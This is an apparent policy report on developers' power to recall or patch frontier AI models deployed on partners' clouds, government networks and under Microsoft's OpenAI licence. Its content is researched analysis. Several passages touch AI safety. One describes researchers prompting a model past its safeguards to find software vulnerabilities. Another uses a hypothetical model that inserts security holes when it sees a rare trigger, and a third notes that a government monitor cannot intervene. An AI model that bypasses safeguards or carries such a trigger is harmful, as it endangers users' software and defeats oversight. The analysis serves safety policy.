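# Developers' rights to withdraw or update frontier AI models held by cloud partners, companies and governments

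## What it takes to withdraw or update a deployed model

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models available, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. Developers sell these models, and much of that business runs on computers belonging to cloud companies, defence contractors and customers with their own data centres. When a developer does not control the machine, its power over the model depends on what the contract allows and who can operate the machine. This matters most when a developer learns, after release, that a model has a serious flaw and wants everyone to stop using it or move to a corrected version.

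### Weights and copies

A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights, which stay fixed unless someone trains the model further. To produce each word of an answer, processors combine the text so far with the weights in a long series of multiplications. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills a terabyte. A network link carrying 100 gigabits a second would take about 80 seconds to deliver that file from a distant store, which is too slow to repeat for every word a chatbot writes, so the weights have to be in memory close to the chips that do the arithmetic.

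When a company offers a model over the internet, users send text to servers that hold the model's weights and receive answers back. Only whoever runs the servers holds the model, usually in many copies. InfoQ (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it deploys Claude on three families of chips (Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's graphics processors and Google's TPUs), each of which needs its own optimisations. Deleting one copy does not affect the others, and each will keep running without contact with the developer unless someone has added a technical control to prevent this, for instance with the hardware encryption known as confidential computing.

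### Five acts

People speak loosely of "pulling" or "patching" a model. The words cover five acts, which need different kinds of access and fix different problems.

The mildest measure is to close a user's account or refuse a class of customer while keeping the model available to everyone else. Anthropic stated in February 2026 that it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Cutting off users deals with misuse but does little about a flaw that any user might trigger.

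Suspending a service cuts off everyone who uses a model through it. The clearest example so far began on 12 June 2026, when the US government barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, so it suspended both models for all users. Its other models stayed available. The directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), published shortly after midnight, reported that the company had disabled all access to the two models late on 12 June. Anthropic therefore acted within about seven hours of receiving the directive, though neither account gives a separate time for the partner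 clouds.

Anthropic's statement described this as "recalling a commercial model", and Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* also calls it a recall. Unlike in a car recall, customers had nothing to send back. Anthropic stopped answering requests to the model, kept the weights, and restored access on its own platforms on 1 July.

Deleting a copy goes further, because the host can then no longer run the model even if it wants to. But each copy has to be deleted separately, and the developer has to know where the copies are. Once weights have leaked or been published, the developer can no longer withdraw the model. PromptRiskDB's *Non-decomissionability of models with open weights* records this risk. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) says that government orders will not always succeed if outsiders already have the weights.

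A developer can also leave the weights alone and change the safety stack, the filters and monitors that run around the model. The June episode ended this way. Amazon researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a better classifier, a small separate model that screens requests and outputs, and reported that it blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model. The new classifier also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding. A model's general release can depend on its safety stack too. According to the same account, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, and Fable 5 went on general sale because its safeguards were stronger.

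However, a filter protects only the deployments where it runs. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that safeguards vary with how a developer makes a model available. For example, improving the commercial classifier would not protect Claude Gov, the version of Claude for US national security users. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene.

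Replacing the model is the usual remedy when the fault lies in the weights. The same court order records that nobody can update a Claude model like conventional software, so Anthropic must train a new model, which completely replaces the old one. Even if the developer starts from the old weights, the host receives a new model with new behaviour to test. Replacement also requires removing the old version, because a host that keeps it as a backup can still run the flawed model.

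### Where the model runs

Five arrangements cover most deployments of closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer has not published:

- The developer's own service: customers send requests over the internet to machines that the developer runs.
- A partner cloud: a company such as Amazon or Google sells access to the model, normally from a copy in its own data centres.
- A partner with its own licence: the partner may build the model into its own products by right, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models.
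- A customer's own hardware: a bank, hospital or ministry runs the model on machines on its own premises.
- A classified network: a military or intelligence agency runs the model on a closed system, often through a contractor. Claude has been available since late 2024 on a platform of the contractor Palantir with clearance up to "secret", Scientific American reported.

Deployments differ in who holds a usable copy of the model, what right the developer has to end its use, who can technically stop that use, and how long stopping it takes.

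The second and third questions often have different answers, though they are easy to confuse. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that these limits were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor directly see whether they were followed. By contrast, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off any customer in minutes, even if its right to do so is disputed afterwards.

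The time required is harder to estimate, because the few measured cases involve different actions. In September 2025 Anthropic fixed a fault in the software that routes requests to its servers. According to FAUN.dev's timeline, which draws on the company's review, Anthropic deployed the fix on 4 September and completed it on Google's cloud on 16 September and on Amazon's on 18 September. The rollout took about two weeks even though no weights had to change. This was a quality problem, and a fix for a dangerous flaw would presumably have moved faster.

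A customer that wants to stop using a model can also be slow to remove it. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. According to the court order, the government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, while the Pentagon gave its own components 180 days to remove the company's products from their systems. The deadline is weak evidence of how fast they could do the work in an emergency. But in October Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the military was reportedly still struggling to remove Claude from mission-critical systems, though the press reports they link to are from March. Removing a component that other software and daily routines depend on takes longer than blocking a website.

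Suppose a developer discovers that one version of its model inserts a security vulnerability into the software it writes when a request contains a rare combination of words. The flaw is in the weights, and that version is running in all five arrangements at once. Where the developer controls the filters, it can try to block the trigger, if it knows the trigger well enough. Elsewhere, it has to persuade or compel someone to stop the model, then deliver a corrected version and make sure the old copy is retired, and the danger lasts until every host has done this.

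### Why developers want the power and customers fear it

The argument for letting developers withdraw a deployed model starts with the limits of testing. Anthropic and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before release, but Anthropic still expected someone to eventually find a way to bypass them broadly. If developers cannot find every fault before release, safety depends partly on their being able to update or withdraw the model afterwards.

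METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that developers' own safety policies set conditions for halting deployment when safeguards prove insufficient. A commitment to halt has little effect on a copy the developer can neither reach nor demand back. *Deployment Corrections*, an incident-response framework for frontier models, therefore advises developers to keep control over access and to establish with downstream users in advance that such corrections are allowed. The framework applies only where the developer or another upstream party controls access through an interface. That control weakens or disappears as copies move onto other people's hardware.

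A host that can stop the model within an hour of a warning from the developer, and is willing to do so, gives much the same protection as a developer that can stop the model itself. However, the host may not act if it doubts the warning or cannot do without the model.

Armed forces have reason to worry about both withdrawals and updates. US Central Command used Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury (Kane and Chaudhry 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). Losing a tool like that in the middle of an operation could lead to deaths. Jeremy Lewin, an under secretary of state, objected that the department "can't trust a system a private company can switch off at any moment" (quoted in *Anthropic and the DoW*). The journalist Timothy B. Lee replied that the Pentagon could simply let the contract lapse. That would address the complaint about one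 supplier, but the same objection would apply to any replacement that its supplier could also switch off.

The Pentagon also feared harmful updates. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in March 2026 that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no articulable basis for suspecting sabotage and observed that many defence IT vendors could slip unwanted functions into an update. An appeals court in a separate case held the fear reasonable, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Whichever court is right about Anthropic, any developer that can push repairs without the operator's approval can also push harmful changes. An operator can close this route by insisting on testing and approving every new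 version, but it can then also refuse or delay a genuine repair.

Foreign customers also worry that the developer may not be the one who decides. In June the US government gave the order, and Anthropic carried it out despite disagreeing. In *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, Tinline (2026) writes that American suppliers offer Britain the most advanced defence technology at the expense of its sovereignty, and argues that Britain can develop such capabilities itself without giving up the alliance. The US government has power over a switch held in San Francisco, so an American company's good intentions only partly address a British commander's concern.

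### What the evidence is

Most of the contracts for these arrangements are unpublished. Standard terms of service are public and show what ordinary customers agree to, but large customers negotiate their own. Developers also publish announcements and incident reviews, which are good sources for dates, but developers have a stake in how they describe events.

Court records are the best source on classified systems, because the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon forced both sides to disclose details they would normally keep private. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic has no access to Claude once it is running in a national security system. Much of the technical detail comes from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. WIRED's *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) quotes Ramasamy as denying any "back door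 or remote 'kill switch'" and as saying that updates need the approval of the government and its cloud provider. Although Anthropic had a strong incentive to stress its lack of control, its account is fairly strong because the government had good reason to contradict it and produced no evidence against it. The account covers Claude on Pentagon systems, and other developers may have agreed to different terms.

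Press reports fill some gaps but vary in quality. *Anthropic Pulls Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After US Export-Control Order* (2026), from the minor outlet The Monexus, reported that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to disable the two models. Neither Anthropic's statement nor Kahn's report from the same night mentions a deadline, so the figure is best treated as unconfirmed. The remaining evidence is inference from how the technology works. This is reliable on some points, such as that a host with usable weights and enough chips can physically keep running a model, but it can't establish what a secret contract obliges that host to do.

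## Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

Microsoft holds its own licence to OpenAI's models, which puts it in a stronger position than a cloud company that only serves a model on the developer's behalf. Such a company may run the model only as part of that service, and its permission normally ends when the developer ends the offering, perhaps after a notice period. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud business, and builds them into its own products, such as the Copilot assistants.

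A host without its own licence needs the developer's continuing consent to host a model, but Microsoft already has OpenAI's consent through 2032. If OpenAI wanted to withdraw a version sooner and Microsoft disagreed, OpenAI would need a contract term allowing it to revoke that consent early. The companies have published only short summaries of the contract, and neither of the two latest mentions withdrawing a model.

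### The AGI exception, 2019 to 2025

In 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest a second billion. In return it received exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reconstructed the deal from more than 200 documents. Many were exhibits in *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission.

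OpenAI announced in 2019 that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Its charter defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the AGI exception through OpenAI's later statements and summarises it as making Microsoft's commercial rights void once OpenAI achieved AGI. The 2019 wording could also be read more narrowly, to mean that Microsoft would keep the older models but have no right to the AGI systems themselves.

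Microsoft then made two larger investments, of up to $2 billion in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. According to a report in The Information, quoted by Willison, under the 2023 agreement OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

The AGI exception was meant to keep the most advanced future systems from a commercial partner, and it would have been a poor tool for withdrawing a faulty model. It depended on how capable or profitable OpenAI's technology had become, so an ordinary model with a dangerous flaw would never have triggered it. OpenAI also couldn't have applied it to a single version, because a declaration of AGI would have changed Microsoft's rights as a whole.

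The 2019 deal also gave Microsoft a veto over some of OpenAI's corporate decisions. An internal OpenAI memo from June of that year, which GeekWire found among the exhibits, lists "Major Decisions" that needed the approval of investors holding a majority of the contributed money. They included changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, so it could block any of them. GeekWire does not mention releasing or retiring a model among these decisions. The veto mattered in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the approval rights covered this conversion. While the two companies were renegotiating the licence, OpenAI therefore also needed Microsoft's agreement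 to restructure.

### The October 2025 agreement

OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October that Microsoft supported the restructuring and held about 27% of the new corporation, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". AGI had been the only published condition that might have ended Microsoft's right to use the models early, and it would no longer do so.

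Other terms still depended on AGI. Until it was reached, Microsoft's rights would remain exclusive, Azure would remain the only cloud offering OpenAI's models through an API (the interface that lets other companies' software send requests to a model), and OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments would continue. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI did not name the panel's members, explain who would choose them or publish the test they would apply.

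The agreement treated one category, research IP, separately. (IP here means intellectual property, including trade secrets.) OpenAI defined research IP as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". Microsoft's rights to it would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The definition leaves out:

- model architecture, the design of the network;
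- model weights;
- inference code, the software that runs a trained model;
- fine-tuning code, the software that trains a finished model further;
- IP relating to data centre hardware and software.

Microsoft kept its rights to everything on this list, so it could run the models itself and, with the fine-tuning code, change how they behave. Losing research IP would have made it harder for Microsoft to learn how OpenAI builds its next models. But neither that loss nor a verified declaration of AGI would have forced Microsoft to stop serving the models it already had.

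OpenAI's definition of research IP gives "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example but excludes weights, which is hard to reconcile. OpenAI may have meant to separate unreleased models, to which Microsoft's rights end by 2030, from released ones, which Microsoft may use through 2032. Under that reading, Microsoft's right to keep running a model could depend on whether OpenAI had released it.

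OpenAI also left "appropriate safety guardrails" undefined. The phrase could refer to filters on the model's outputs, security standards for storing the weights, limits on who may use the model, or a right to suspend the model. OpenAI did not say who would judge whether a guardrail was appropriate, or what would happen if the companies disagreed. In the announcement, the phrase applies only to Microsoft's rights to models developed after AGI. If the contract limits the phrase in the same way, the guardrails would not help OpenAI recall a model that nobody had declared to be AGI.

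Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power, which OpenAI described as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models. The clause implies that Microsoft may build new models on OpenAI's technology. If an OpenAI model proved flawed, OpenAI might therefore need to worry about any models Microsoft had built from it, as well as copies of it.

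### The amendment of 27 April 2026

The new agreement lasted six months. In February 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and the two companies announced that Amazon's cloud would be the exclusive outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026). On 27 February OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that their contract's definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, were unchanged.

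Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI amended the contract. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would keep its licence to models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively. Microsoft posted a matching announcement.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity | Until AGI | None |
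| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a total cap, independent of technical progress |
| Research IP | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| Expert panel | Verifies a declaration of AGI | Not mentioned |
| Safety guardrails | "Appropriate" ones, for models developed after AGI | Not mentioned |
| Withdrawing a model | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

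Willison and Foley both conclude that the AGI clause is gone, citing the statement that payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". They are right about the payments, and exclusivity no longer depends on AGI because Microsoft has already given it up. Their conclusion is less certain for research IP. An amendment normally leaves in place whatever it doesn't change, so Microsoft's access to OpenAI's development methods may still end early if a panel verifies AGI. The companies may equally have dropped both that condition and the panel, and neither announcement makes clear which is the case.

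The uncertainty makes little difference for a deployed model, because OpenAI had already agreed in October 2025 that Microsoft could use its models after AGI, and in April 2026 it confirmed the 2032 date without any condition. Whether the guardrails still apply matters more, because they would be the only safety condition on the licence that either company has made public.

Microsoft can still do everything it could before it lost exclusivity, but OpenAI can now supply other hosts too. Amazon began previewing OpenAI's models on its cloud platform less than 24 hours after the announcement, GeekWire reported. OpenAI now depends less on one distributor, but it will have more companies to contact if it ever needs to withdraw a version.

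### Who runs OpenAI's models on Azure

OpenAI's models run in Microsoft's data centres under two arrangements. In one, OpenAI is a customer that rents computing power from Microsoft for its own services, including ChatGPT. In October 2025 it contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft owns these machines, but OpenAI runs the software on them and can take a model version offline without asking Microsoft.

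In the other arrangement, Microsoft is the seller. Businesses buy access to OpenAI's models from Microsoft through a service long known as Azure OpenAI, now part of its Foundry platform. Microsoft's documentation for the service has stated that Microsoft hosts the models in its own Azure environment and that the service does not interact with the ones OpenAI operates. If OpenAI switched off a version in ChatGPT and in its own API, Azure customers could therefore go on using it until Microsoft acted. (Microsoft also sells Anthropic's Claude through Foundry, on different terms.)

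Under its terms with Azure customers, Microsoft may suspend a customer who breaks its acceptable use policy, and it retires old model versions on a schedule. As of 2025, it kept a generally available model for at least a year and gave at least 60 days' notice before retiring it, so that customers could test their software on a newer version. Sixty days would be far too long to keep offering a model that was writing security holes into customers' code. Microsoft could presumably act faster in an emergency, but this would break applications that relied on the old version.

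These terms are between Microsoft and its customers. They show that Microsoft carries out suspensions and retirements on Azure, but do not give OpenAI a right to order either.

Microsoft chooses which model answers a request in Copilot and its other products, and can change the model without each customer having to migrate. It may also have altered the models it uses. On its earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft said that it was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to improve results on its product evaluations and reduce costs. It did not say then whether this meant changing the weights. If it did, a flaw in the original model could persist in Microsoft's modified versions, and OpenAI might not know how many of those versions there were.

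### The search for the contract

In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) reported the new agreement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission by attaching the companies' blog post as an exhibit. The post is no more detailed than OpenAI's announcement, so investors learned nothing more from it about withdrawal.

US rules require a listed company to file any licence on which its business materially depends. In its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft says it believes its research and product development are "not materially dependent on any single license". The statement does not name OpenAI, but if Microsoft takes the same view of its OpenAI licence, it could argue that it does not have to file the contract.

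The exhibits in *Musk v. OpenAI* reveal more, but mostly about money and control. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023 that set out Microsoft's target return. California Insider reported that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board had this target rising by 20% a year from 2025. Neither account describes terms for suspending or recalling a model. GeekWire warns that the exhibits it examined were a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. Musk's case concerned OpenAI's nonprofit mission, so his lawyers had little reason to look for a clause about retiring a model version.

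A stock market listing by OpenAI could make more of its agreement with Microsoft public. Wealth Professional's *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent* reported in June 2026 that the company had filed to go public. Windows Central's *Microsoft could be OpenAI's biggest partner and most substantial IPO risk* describes an earlier prospectus-like document in which OpenAI told investors that its close ties to Microsoft might be a risk to its business. OpenAI would find it harder than Microsoft to argue that the agreement is immaterial. But companies can often black out commercially sensitive passages in the contracts they file.

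### If OpenAI asked and Microsoft declined

Suppose the flawed version in the earlier example, which writes vulnerable code in response to a rare trigger, is an OpenAI model. OpenAI stops serving it and asks Microsoft to do the same. Microsoft replies that the trigger is too rare to justify disrupting its customers, and that it will retire the version on the normal schedule.

The published terms favour Microsoft. It has a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, and in October 2025 OpenAI confirmed that this included the weights and the code to run them. OpenAI stated no exception for models it later regrets releasing. If the contract is as simple as the published summary, Microsoft can refuse to withdraw a model, and OpenAI would have to persuade it.

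OpenAI could answer that the licence covers only the models it currently offers, so Microsoft would have to move to the replacement once OpenAI retired a version. OpenAI might also argue that a version it keeps only for study has become a model for "research only", a category in which Microsoft's rights do not last as long. This second argument is weaker, because OpenAI wrote of models *intended* for internal use. That wording suggests that a model's original purpose counts, and a model that Microsoft has been selling to the public was plainly intended for release. Microsoft's rights to research IP may also last through 2030, so reclassifying the model would not necessarily end its use today.

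The contract may also contain a safety clause that neither company has announced. It might let OpenAI suspend a model after a serious incident, require Microsoft to install security updates, or send disagreements to a joint committee. The April announcement describes the amendment in five short points, and a contract worth this much must contain much more. That the announcements don't mention a safety clause is only weak evidence that none exists, because they are written for investors and customers.

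The public text favours Microsoft but does not settle the central question. It also does not cover whether Microsoft must delete its copies when the licence expires, whether it must tell OpenAI about modified versions, or whether OpenAI may end the licence early if Microsoft breaches it. The remedies a court could order in a dispute are a separate matter, and getting a ruling would take time.

If Microsoft runs the service as its documentation describes, OpenAI cannot switch the version off on Azure, even if the contract allows it. OpenAI can offer Microsoft a corrected model and warn Microsoft's customers about the danger. It could also threaten to withhold future models, though doing so might breach the contract.

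Microsoft would usually have good reasons to agree to stop using a flawed model. Its customers would suffer from the flaw, and a scandal would reduce the value of its stake in OpenAI. Stopping one model has also become easier as Microsoft has gained alternatives. David Berry, an analyst whom Foley quotes, observed that Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI and working with Anthropic. Microsoft is most likely to refuse when the evidence of danger is ambiguous and the replacement is worse at something customers pay for.

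### Two episodes from the partnership's past

OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023 showed how Microsoft understood its licence. The board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on Friday 17 November, and by that weekend most of the staff might have left. Microsoft had to reassure customers whose products depended on OpenAI's models. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in interviews over the following days that Microsoft had the rights and capability to carry on even if OpenAI disappeared.

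Nadella was speaking to calm customers and investors, and did not publish the contract terms behind the claim. A contract could easily let Microsoft keep using the models if OpenAI collapsed without letting it ignore a safety warning from OpenAI while the company was still operating. Still, the statements are evidence that Microsoft did not think it needed OpenAI's day-to-day cooperation to keep the models running.

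Microsoft's private actions suggest that it valued OpenAI's staff as well as the licence. Within about a day and a half of Altman's dismissal, it had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary to employ him and any colleagues who followed, according to messages GeekWire obtained. Nadella later confirmed that hiring the team would have cost roughly $25 billion, and testified that the worst outcome would have been losing those people to competitors. Microsoft could run the existing models without them, but improving the models or correcting a serious fault in the weights would have been much harder.

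The other episode involved the companies' joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review powerful new models before release. In June 2024 the New York Times reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used the model. It then acknowledged that Bing had run small trials with an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the trials beforehand.

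The trials were limited and took place before the current contract, so they are a poor guide to what Microsoft would do about a known, serious flaw. But they show that a partner with its own copy of a model could release it to users before a joint review. The board's reported task was to approve releases, and neither company has said publicly that the board could order Microsoft to stop using a model already in service.

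## Models hosted on Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each run a catalogue through which businesses can use models from many developers. Amazon's is Bedrock, Microsoft's is Foundry, and Google's is the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. For most of these models, the cloud company has not announced a licence like the one Microsoft has to OpenAI's models. It offers a model because the developer agreed to list it, so one might expect the developer to be able to withdraw it.

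Claude is the most useful example because all three companies sell it but don't all host it in the same way. Cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). If Anthropic withdrew a model only from its own website and API, many paying users could therefore keep using it.

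### How Claude reaches a Bedrock customer

Anthropic first delivers the finished model to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS keeps a separate "model deployment account" for each developer, which the developer cannot access. Each account is a walled-off set of computing resources with its own permissions. AWS's data protection guide for Bedrock has described one such account per developer in each region (a group of data centres in one area), with AWS making a full copy of the developer's software in each account. So there are probably many copies of a popular model on Bedrock, all in accounts that AWS controls.

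AWS runs Claude on Bedrock. Anthropic tells customers in *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* that "Anthropic personnel have no access to the inference infrastructure". This appeals to banks and hospitals, which want their data to stay with a cloud company they already trust, but it also means that Anthropic's engineers cannot log in and shut down a model version.

To use a model on Bedrock, a customer needs an AWS account. AWS says that when someone in the account first calls a model sold through its marketplace, Bedrock tries to enable the model for the whole account, after which colleagues can call it without their own marketplace permissions. Each request names a particular model version and goes to an AWS address. AWS checks the caller's credentials, runs the model and returns the answer. Anthropic lists 27 regions where customers can make these requests. The charge appears on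 the AWS bill under the developer's name, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*.

AWS does not pass prompts or answers to the developer, even when it stores them. It used to say that it did not store them, but it now makes exceptions for some of the strongest models. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, in the edition for AWS's European sovereign cloud, states that AWS keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days to look for misuse. AWS staff may review what its classifiers flag. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic.

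Anthropic keeps some influence over who uses Claude on Bedrock. A customer can raise its limit to 5 million input tokens (fragments of text) a minute without Anthropic's approval, which implies that a higher limit requires it. Anthropic's terms on Bedrock also incorporate its list of supported countries. But AWS operates both controls, so Anthropic's decisions take effect only when AWS carries them out.

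### Google, Foundry and the service Anthropic runs on AWS

Google's arrangement resembles Bedrock's. Google Cloud offers partner models as a managed service, so customers send requests to Google's addresses and never deal with the machines. Google's rules for Claude are in *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, a Google Cloud page on monitoring for abuse. Anthropic's commercial terms govern a customer's use of Claude there, but Google can suspend or end the customer's access for breaking Google's rules. The platform also offers OpenAI's recent GPT models.

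Google shares more data with developers than AWS does. It logs all prompts and responses for models it classes as "Advanced AI", including every version of Fable and Mythos, and both Google and the developer run automated tools on the logs. Anthropic requires customers to agree to share this data with it before they can use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Yet Fable 5 is also on Bedrock, where AWS shares nothing. This suggests that each host negotiates its own terms, and that Anthropic does not always get as much access to usage data as it would like.

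Anthropic may also help decide which customers can use Claude through Google. *Privacy, Vertex and Claude 3*, a reply in Google's community forum from the time of Claude 3, describes Anthropic reviewing each request for access. The process may have changed since then.

On Microsoft Foundry, by contrast, Microsoft states that Anthropic operates the inference and is responsible for the service-level agreement, the promise about how reliably the service will work. Customers can choose a version "Hosted on Azure" or one "Hosted on Anthropic", but Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes both as services that Anthropic operates. Only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models run on Azure machines. The Fable and Mythos models, Anthropic's most capable, run only on Anthropic's own infrastructure. Microsoft manages identity, billing and the interface that receives requests, according to Microsoft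 documentation cited in *Clarification Need* (Meyer, 2026), a customer's query on Microsoft's forum.

Microsoft runs the inference for OpenAI's models on Azure (InfoQ, 2026), whereas Anthropic runs it for Claude on Foundry. A company that uses GPT and Claude through the same Foundry account therefore relies on Microsoft to stop GPT and on Anthropic to stop Claude.

AWS customers can also buy Claude from Anthropic without using Bedrock. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes a service that Anthropic operates and sells through AWS's marketplace, while AWS checks customers' credentials and bills them. AWS describes the same division of work. Since September 2026, new customers' requests have run on AWS machines, as they do on Bedrock, but Anthropic controls the software on those machines.

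| Service | Who runs Claude | Who contracts with the customer | Who can cut off a customer | Who can switch off a version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Anthropic and AWS | AWS; Anthropic has a right to, but needs AWS to act | AWS |
| Google (formerly Vertex AI) | Google | Anthropic and Google | Google; Anthropic has a right to, but probably needs Google to act | Google |
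| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic, through Microsoft's marketplace | Anthropic or Microsoft | Anthropic; Microsoft could block requests |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic and AWS | Anthropic or AWS | Anthropic; AWS could block requests |

The entries on blocking requests are inferences based on who operates the service that receives the requests. The Google entry on switching off a version is also an inference, because Google describes a managed service but doesn't specify what Anthropic's staff can access.

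Anthropic notes that customers can run work on more than one of these services and "fail over between them", so their software switches to another service when one stops responding. This is good practice for handling outages, but it could undermine a withdrawal. If Anthropic switched off a version on its own services first, some customers' software would automatically send the same requests to the copy on Bedrock.

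### What the public terms allow in an emergency

AWS runs the models on Bedrock, but other companies sell some of them. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, a list of licence terms, lists Anthropic as the seller of Claude, and customers who use Claude accept Anthropic's commercial terms. AWS sells Alibaba's Qwen models under the licences Alibaba published with the weights, so Alibaba has no sales contract with Bedrock customers that it could suspend. Ending AWS's service would not withdraw the Qwen models, because anyone can download the weights.

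Anthropic's terms for Bedrock, dated August 2025, let it suspend a customer's access to all or part of its services on several grounds:

- it reasonably believes there is a risk to the services, or an attack on them;
- the customer is breaking the law, Anthropic's policies or its restrictions on use;
- the law prohibits Anthropic from providing the service;
- providing the service would become materially more expensive;
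- a supplier cuts off something that Anthropic needs to provide it.

The list includes a rise in costs but not a dangerous fault in the model. The closest listed ground is a "risk" to the services. Anthropic could argue that a coding service is plainly at risk if it writes security holes into customers' software. A customer could answer that the service is working as before and that only the customer's software is in danger. Anthropic's reading seems natural to me, but it might seem less so to an arbitrator, who would have to decide whether the clause was written for cyberattacks.

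The stakes in that argument are small. If the suspension falls within the terms, Anthropic owes the customer nothing for the resulting losses. If it doesn't, the terms still exclude lost profits and cap most claims at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The terms let customers use "the Services" but don't require Anthropic to keep any particular version available. Anthropic must give 30 days' notice to end the whole contract without a reason, but it can end the contract immediately if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits the service.

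AWS has its own contract with the customer, the AWS customer agreement, which governs third-party content alongside the developer's separate terms. AWS may suspend a customer's access to any model if the customer breaks the applicable rules or does not answer questions about its use. AWS may also suspend or end a preview service at any time, which would include a model not yet in general release. Its right to disable "Prohibited Content" without notice under a government order applies only to material that customers put on AWS.

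There is less evidence on AWS's terms for models already on general release. ConductAtlas, a website that automatically catalogues terms of service, lists a clause that would let AWS discontinue any Bedrock model at any time with notice. An automated record is a poor guide to exact wording, and the length of the notice could matter a great deal in an emergency. Google's published rules on suspension cover customers who misuse a model, not problems with the model itself.

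All these terms protect Anthropic and the hosts against customer complaints. They don't establish whether Anthropic can require AWS or Google to stop serving a model, because that depends on private agreements between the companies.

### The June 2026 shutdown on Bedrock

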